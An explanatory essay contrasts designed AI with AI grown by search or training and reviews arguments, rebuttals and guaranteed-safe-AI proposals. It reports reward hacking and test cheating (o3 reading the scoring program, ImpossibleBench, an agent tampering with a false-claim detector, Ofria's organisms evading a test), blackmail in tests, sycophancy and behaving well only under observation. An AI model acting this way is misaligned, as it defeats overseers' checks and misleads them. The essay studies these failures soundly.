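Even a designer who understands every part of a capable system can't predict everything it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, since a program limited to moves they could think of would not have beaten Kasparov. They could predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win, because they had built it to search for wins. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the makers of a general AI would have to verify what it is trying to do, because they can't check its behaviour in every situation. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic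 Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues likewise seek guarantees about an AI's aims rather than about outcomes. They add that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would come to value their own reproduction.

Yudkowsky had argued against search more directly in 2008. Evolved code, he wrote, does what its makers ask most of the time in the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else. He thought this ruled out evolutionary methods for an AI that rewrites itself repeatedly, because each rewrite has to preserve its goal exactly. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of doing so, the chance of the goal surviving 1,000 rewrites would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. That calculation assumes that nobody notices and corrects a mistake along the way, and whether that assumption holds is one of the main points in dispute today.

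### Clune on the dangers of his own path

Clune wants more researchers to work on AI-generating algorithms, but he thinks this approach is more dangerous than building an AI by hand. He worries that the resulting AI could arrive suddenly and that people would have less control over its values.

The settings that make an evolutionary algorithm succeed might also make the agents it produces more dangerous. A researcher might copy the competition that drove evolution on Earth, and the agents might then become violent or deceitful because those traits helped them survive. This could happen by accident, if the researcher didn't realise what the simulated world rewarded. It could also happen knowingly, because if people believe ruthless competition is the fastest route to general AI, some organisation will be tempted to use it.

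Clune also expects an AI-generating algorithm to produce a system that is larger and harder to understand than the manual path would. He admits that this may not matter much, since ordinary networks are already hard to understand and will get harder as they grow. Safety depends on how well people understand a system at about the time it becomes powerful, because explanations years later are too late to help.

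Clune's last concern is that the agents themselves might suffer. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, and a simulated evolution might repeat this if its agents can feel. Clune sees no good reason to assume that they never will, though he knows that many people will dismiss the idea. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status, so an evolved mind would matter as much as a designed mind with the same abilities and experiences. But an evolutionary search could create and discard billions of agents, whereas a designer might build only a few prototypes.

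Clune published anyway because he thought society is better off knowing about the risks and would probably take this path regardless if it were the fastest. Some people he respected disagreed. His reasons justify warning about the path better than they justify the paper's call for more investment in it.

### "Grown, not crafted"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, extended the case against search to all of today's leading AI systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers grow these systems and do not craft them. The argument, which they also set out in the book's online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, goes roughly as follows:

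1. Developers reward an AI's behaviour without choosing the mechanisms inside it that produce the behaviour.
2. Training keeps whatever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behaviour, which may be a crude substitute for the goal the developers had in mind.
3. The substitute and the goal come apart once the AI is more intelligent and has more options.
4. A superintelligent AI that pursued such a substitute would kill everyone as a side effect, and nobody would get a second chance to correct it.

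Their evidence for the middle steps comes mainly from biology. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now have an urge to hide nuts, probably without knowing that winter is coming. Evolution could in principle have produced a squirrel that planned for winter to have more offspring, but such a squirrel would have needed a far more sophisticated brain. Similarly, our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar because sweet foods were usually nutritious, but people now make sweets that are bad for them.

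Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots already have urges of this kind. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and some models kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality. The training data is also ambiguous, because helping the user and getting the user to say you helped would usually earn the same reward.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He denies that human history is an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by selecting the genes that build them, and each brain then learns for itself. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years that natural selection takes to make one. A person who grows up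 among sweet shops has therefore had different training from a person who grew up foraging. By comparing them, we learn what happens when we train two systems differently, but little about what happens when we train one system and then use it in a new environment.

This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI training is safe. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that Pope claims the human example doesn't support anyone's case. Developers normally train a language model, freeze its parameters and then let people use it in ways the training never covered. Finding out whether its behaviour holds up in those uses requires evidence from AI systems, as Pope recommends.

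Pope's objection is also much less reassuring about Clune's path than about ordinary training. Pope says a developer could reproduce evolution's failure only by building an outer search over inner learners, giving the learners vastly more computation than the search, and leaving them unsupervised. He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. An AI-generating algorithm does have an outer search over inner learners, so the comparison with evolution is at least a fair one, although Pope doubts that an extreme imbalance in computation would be efficient, and a careful researcher could supervise the learners.

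Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond to the book itself. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They deny that training leaves an AI's motives as unpredictable as evolution left ours. Natural selection can change only the genome, which is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

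They also reject the claim that developers get only one chance. They expect a long series of AIs between one that is powerless and one that could defeat humanity, each able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Microsoft is in a similar position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when the models became much better at following instructions. This reply depends on the problems being visible. If an AI behaved well only while it was weak, or only under observation, its developers wouldn't see the problems they needed to fix.

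Most of the disagreement about evidence concerns a list of incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as support for "alien drives", including models that resorted to blackmail in tests and a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, so the list fits "human drives" better. But *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, points out that you don't have to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. A network that learned to predict human text could therefore sound human without having human motives. Barnett and colleagues object that such an argument can explain away any good behaviour, just as someone could suspect that a colleague who brings in biscuits is planning to poison the office.

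Both sides have a point, but more chatbot transcripts won't settle the disagreement, because the two theories predict much the same ones. Researchers would have to find out what the network computes when it behaves well. Human motives might not be reassuring either. One reader of the essay remarked that a superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be a disaster.

### Wild animals and dogs

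*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* keeps the comparison with biology but replaces natural selection with a breeder, who chooses what to select for. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich develop a similar idea against a different evolutionary argument, Dan Hendrycks's from 2023, which is more about competition between finished AI systems than about training. Natural selection needs only variation, differences in how well the variants survive and reproduce, and inheritance. Hendrycks argues that competing AI products will meet all three conditions, and so expects selection to favour selfish AIs that seek power.

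Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient breeds because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. Whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 came from engineers deciding what to build, not from GPT-4 outcompeting other models in the wild. Those engineers could borrow ideas from any other system instead of waiting for small mutations in one line of descent.

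Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous. Clune's competitive worlds could come close to this inside a simulation, because the researcher would set the rules but competition among the agents would largely determine which of them survived.

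An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Their reply works against Hendrycks, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a separate account of where an unwanted goal could come from. Boudry and Friederich also set aside instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, which could make it dangerous even if nothing had selected it for selfishness.

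### Searches that exploit their scores

Direct evidence supports one part of the argument about growing AI, that search often achieves a high score in a way nobody intended. Researchers in digital evolution had traded stories about this for decades before Lehman, Clune and dozens of colleagues collected them in 2018. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly, some grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

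In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because some organisms had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not copying themselves. These organisms had no understanding of the test. Ofria's rule had deleted the other fast copiers, which behaved the same way in the test as they did elsewhere.

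Researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were funny, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of tasks. METR suspected that the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which had already been computed there, and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times, in a separate conversation, whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

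Later that year, other researchers measured cheating more cleanly with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their written instructions. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. The researchers built the tasks to tempt models, so this isn't the rate of cheating in ordinary work. Stricter instructions also greatly reduced the rate.

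Evolution guided by language models has the same problem, as with the winning prompts that crashed Kramár and colleagues' servers. An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports on an agent that was scored on reducing its own false claims and got a perfect score by interfering with the researchers' method for detecting them.

A small amount of cheating can grow quickly under selection. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating always earns the reward, and honest attempts earn it 20% of the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its success, the odds of cheating rise fivefold per round, and after three rounds the model cheats in 56% of its attempts.

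This supports the claim that developers don't reliably get what they intended. It is weaker evidence that models will end up with lasting alien goals, because a model that cheats on a coding test may have no goal beyond passing it. Design is also part of the remedy, since people write the scoring rules and can fix them. But someone has to notice the cheating first, which gets harder as the work becomes too long or difficult for people to check.

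### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to bring engineering-style assurance to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, a limit on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

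For example, a factory robot arm might be required never to hit a worker. Its world model could allow a person to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the arm needs half a second to stop, it has to begin stopping when anyone comes within a metre of its reach. The proof doesn't depend on predicting what the worker will do, because it covers every movement up to that speed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this kind of deliberate overestimate where feasible, and doesn't require a complete model of the world. But overestimating reduces performance. To allow for someone running at 6 metres per second, the arm would have to stop for anyone within three metres, and in a busy factory it might hardly ever move.

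When a model gives probabilities instead of safe limits, small errors in those probabilities can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, an AI has at most a one in a million chance of doing harm during a task of 1,000 steps. If the model's probabilities could be wrong by one in 10,000 at each step, the real risk could be as high as about 10% (1,000 × 0.0001), which is 100,000 times the proven limit.

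The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop tools for this approach. It planned for AI systems to help experts write the world models and specifications, and to produce proofs that a simpler program could check. Proposed uses included managing electricity grids, where engineers already have good mathematical models.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a related system called Scientist AI in 2025 and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. One part would generate explanations of the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. This would give weaker assurance than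 a proof, because a trained network would make the estimates.

No developer has yet given a general AI a guarantee of this kind, and in 2026 researchers were still working on the foundations. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents as a "vision" the idea of learned world models that a computer can formally analyse, though it cites early work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model's simplified picture departed from the original. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to a dangerous decision, and can persist when the system updates itself.

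### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A proof protects people only if the specification covers what they care about and the assumptions hold in practice. Engineers have made mistakes about both in software designed entirely by people. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Ariane 5's navigation software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, stored a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold numbers up to 32,767. Engineers had left that value without protection against overflow, partly to save computing time and partly because it could not get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the value overflowed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran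 identical software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engines as far as they would go.

The board of inquiry found that the requirements for the navigation unit had not included Ariane 5's trajectory. A correct proof that the software met those requirements would therefore not have prevented the accident. The accident also counts against the idea that engineers can safely reuse designed parts because they understand them, since the unit's description left out a condition that had always been true before.

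Design did make the fault easier to find and fix. The board traced the accident to a particular number conversion and reported within about six weeks. Engineers could repair that fault and look for others like it, whereas a developer who retrains a network to stop one kind of cheating often can't tell whether the retraining removed the cause or only the symptom.

### When one component comes from search

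Most practical proposals would put at least one trained network inside a designed system. The network's role determines how much designers can still guarantee about the system.

The guarantee can still hold in full if the network only makes suggestions. Suppose a trained network chooses the robot arm's movements, but a small, verified program checks each one and stops the arm if a person is too close. The proof then relies on the checking program, the brakes and the assumptions about people, and it holds however the network works inside. Engineers have used this arrangement for decades to try out complex controllers safely. The same arrangement is used when a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them.

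The guarantee is much weaker if the network supplies the facts. The checking program has to know where people are, and a trained network that reads camera images may be its only source. Suppose that the network misses a person in one image out of 1,000 and the camera takes ten images a second. The misses aren't independent, because someone crouching under a reflective sheet, for example, might be invisible to the network in every image. If they were independent, the chance of missing someone in five given images in a row, or for half a second, would be one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The failure rate instead depends on how often people do things that the training images didn't include, and a proof about the checking program can't establish how often that happens. Engineers can rely less on the network by adding a simpler sensor, such as a light beam that stops the arm when anything crosses it.

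A network that learns to get as much done as possible without triggering a trained guardrail will tend to find actions that the guardrail wrongly allows, just as o3 found faults in the scoring program. Bengio's guardrail would have this problem if developers trained another AI against it, even if Scientist AI itself had no goals.

Proving that a general AI is safe is difficult mostly because of the world model and the specification. A robot arm does harm by hitting someone, which engineers can describe in terms of distance and speed. An AI that advises a government or runs a laboratory could do harm by influencing what people believe and decide, and nobody has a model of those effects that is good enough to support a proof. Its developers could still prove narrower things, such as which files it can open, how much money it can spend or whether a person can always switch it off.
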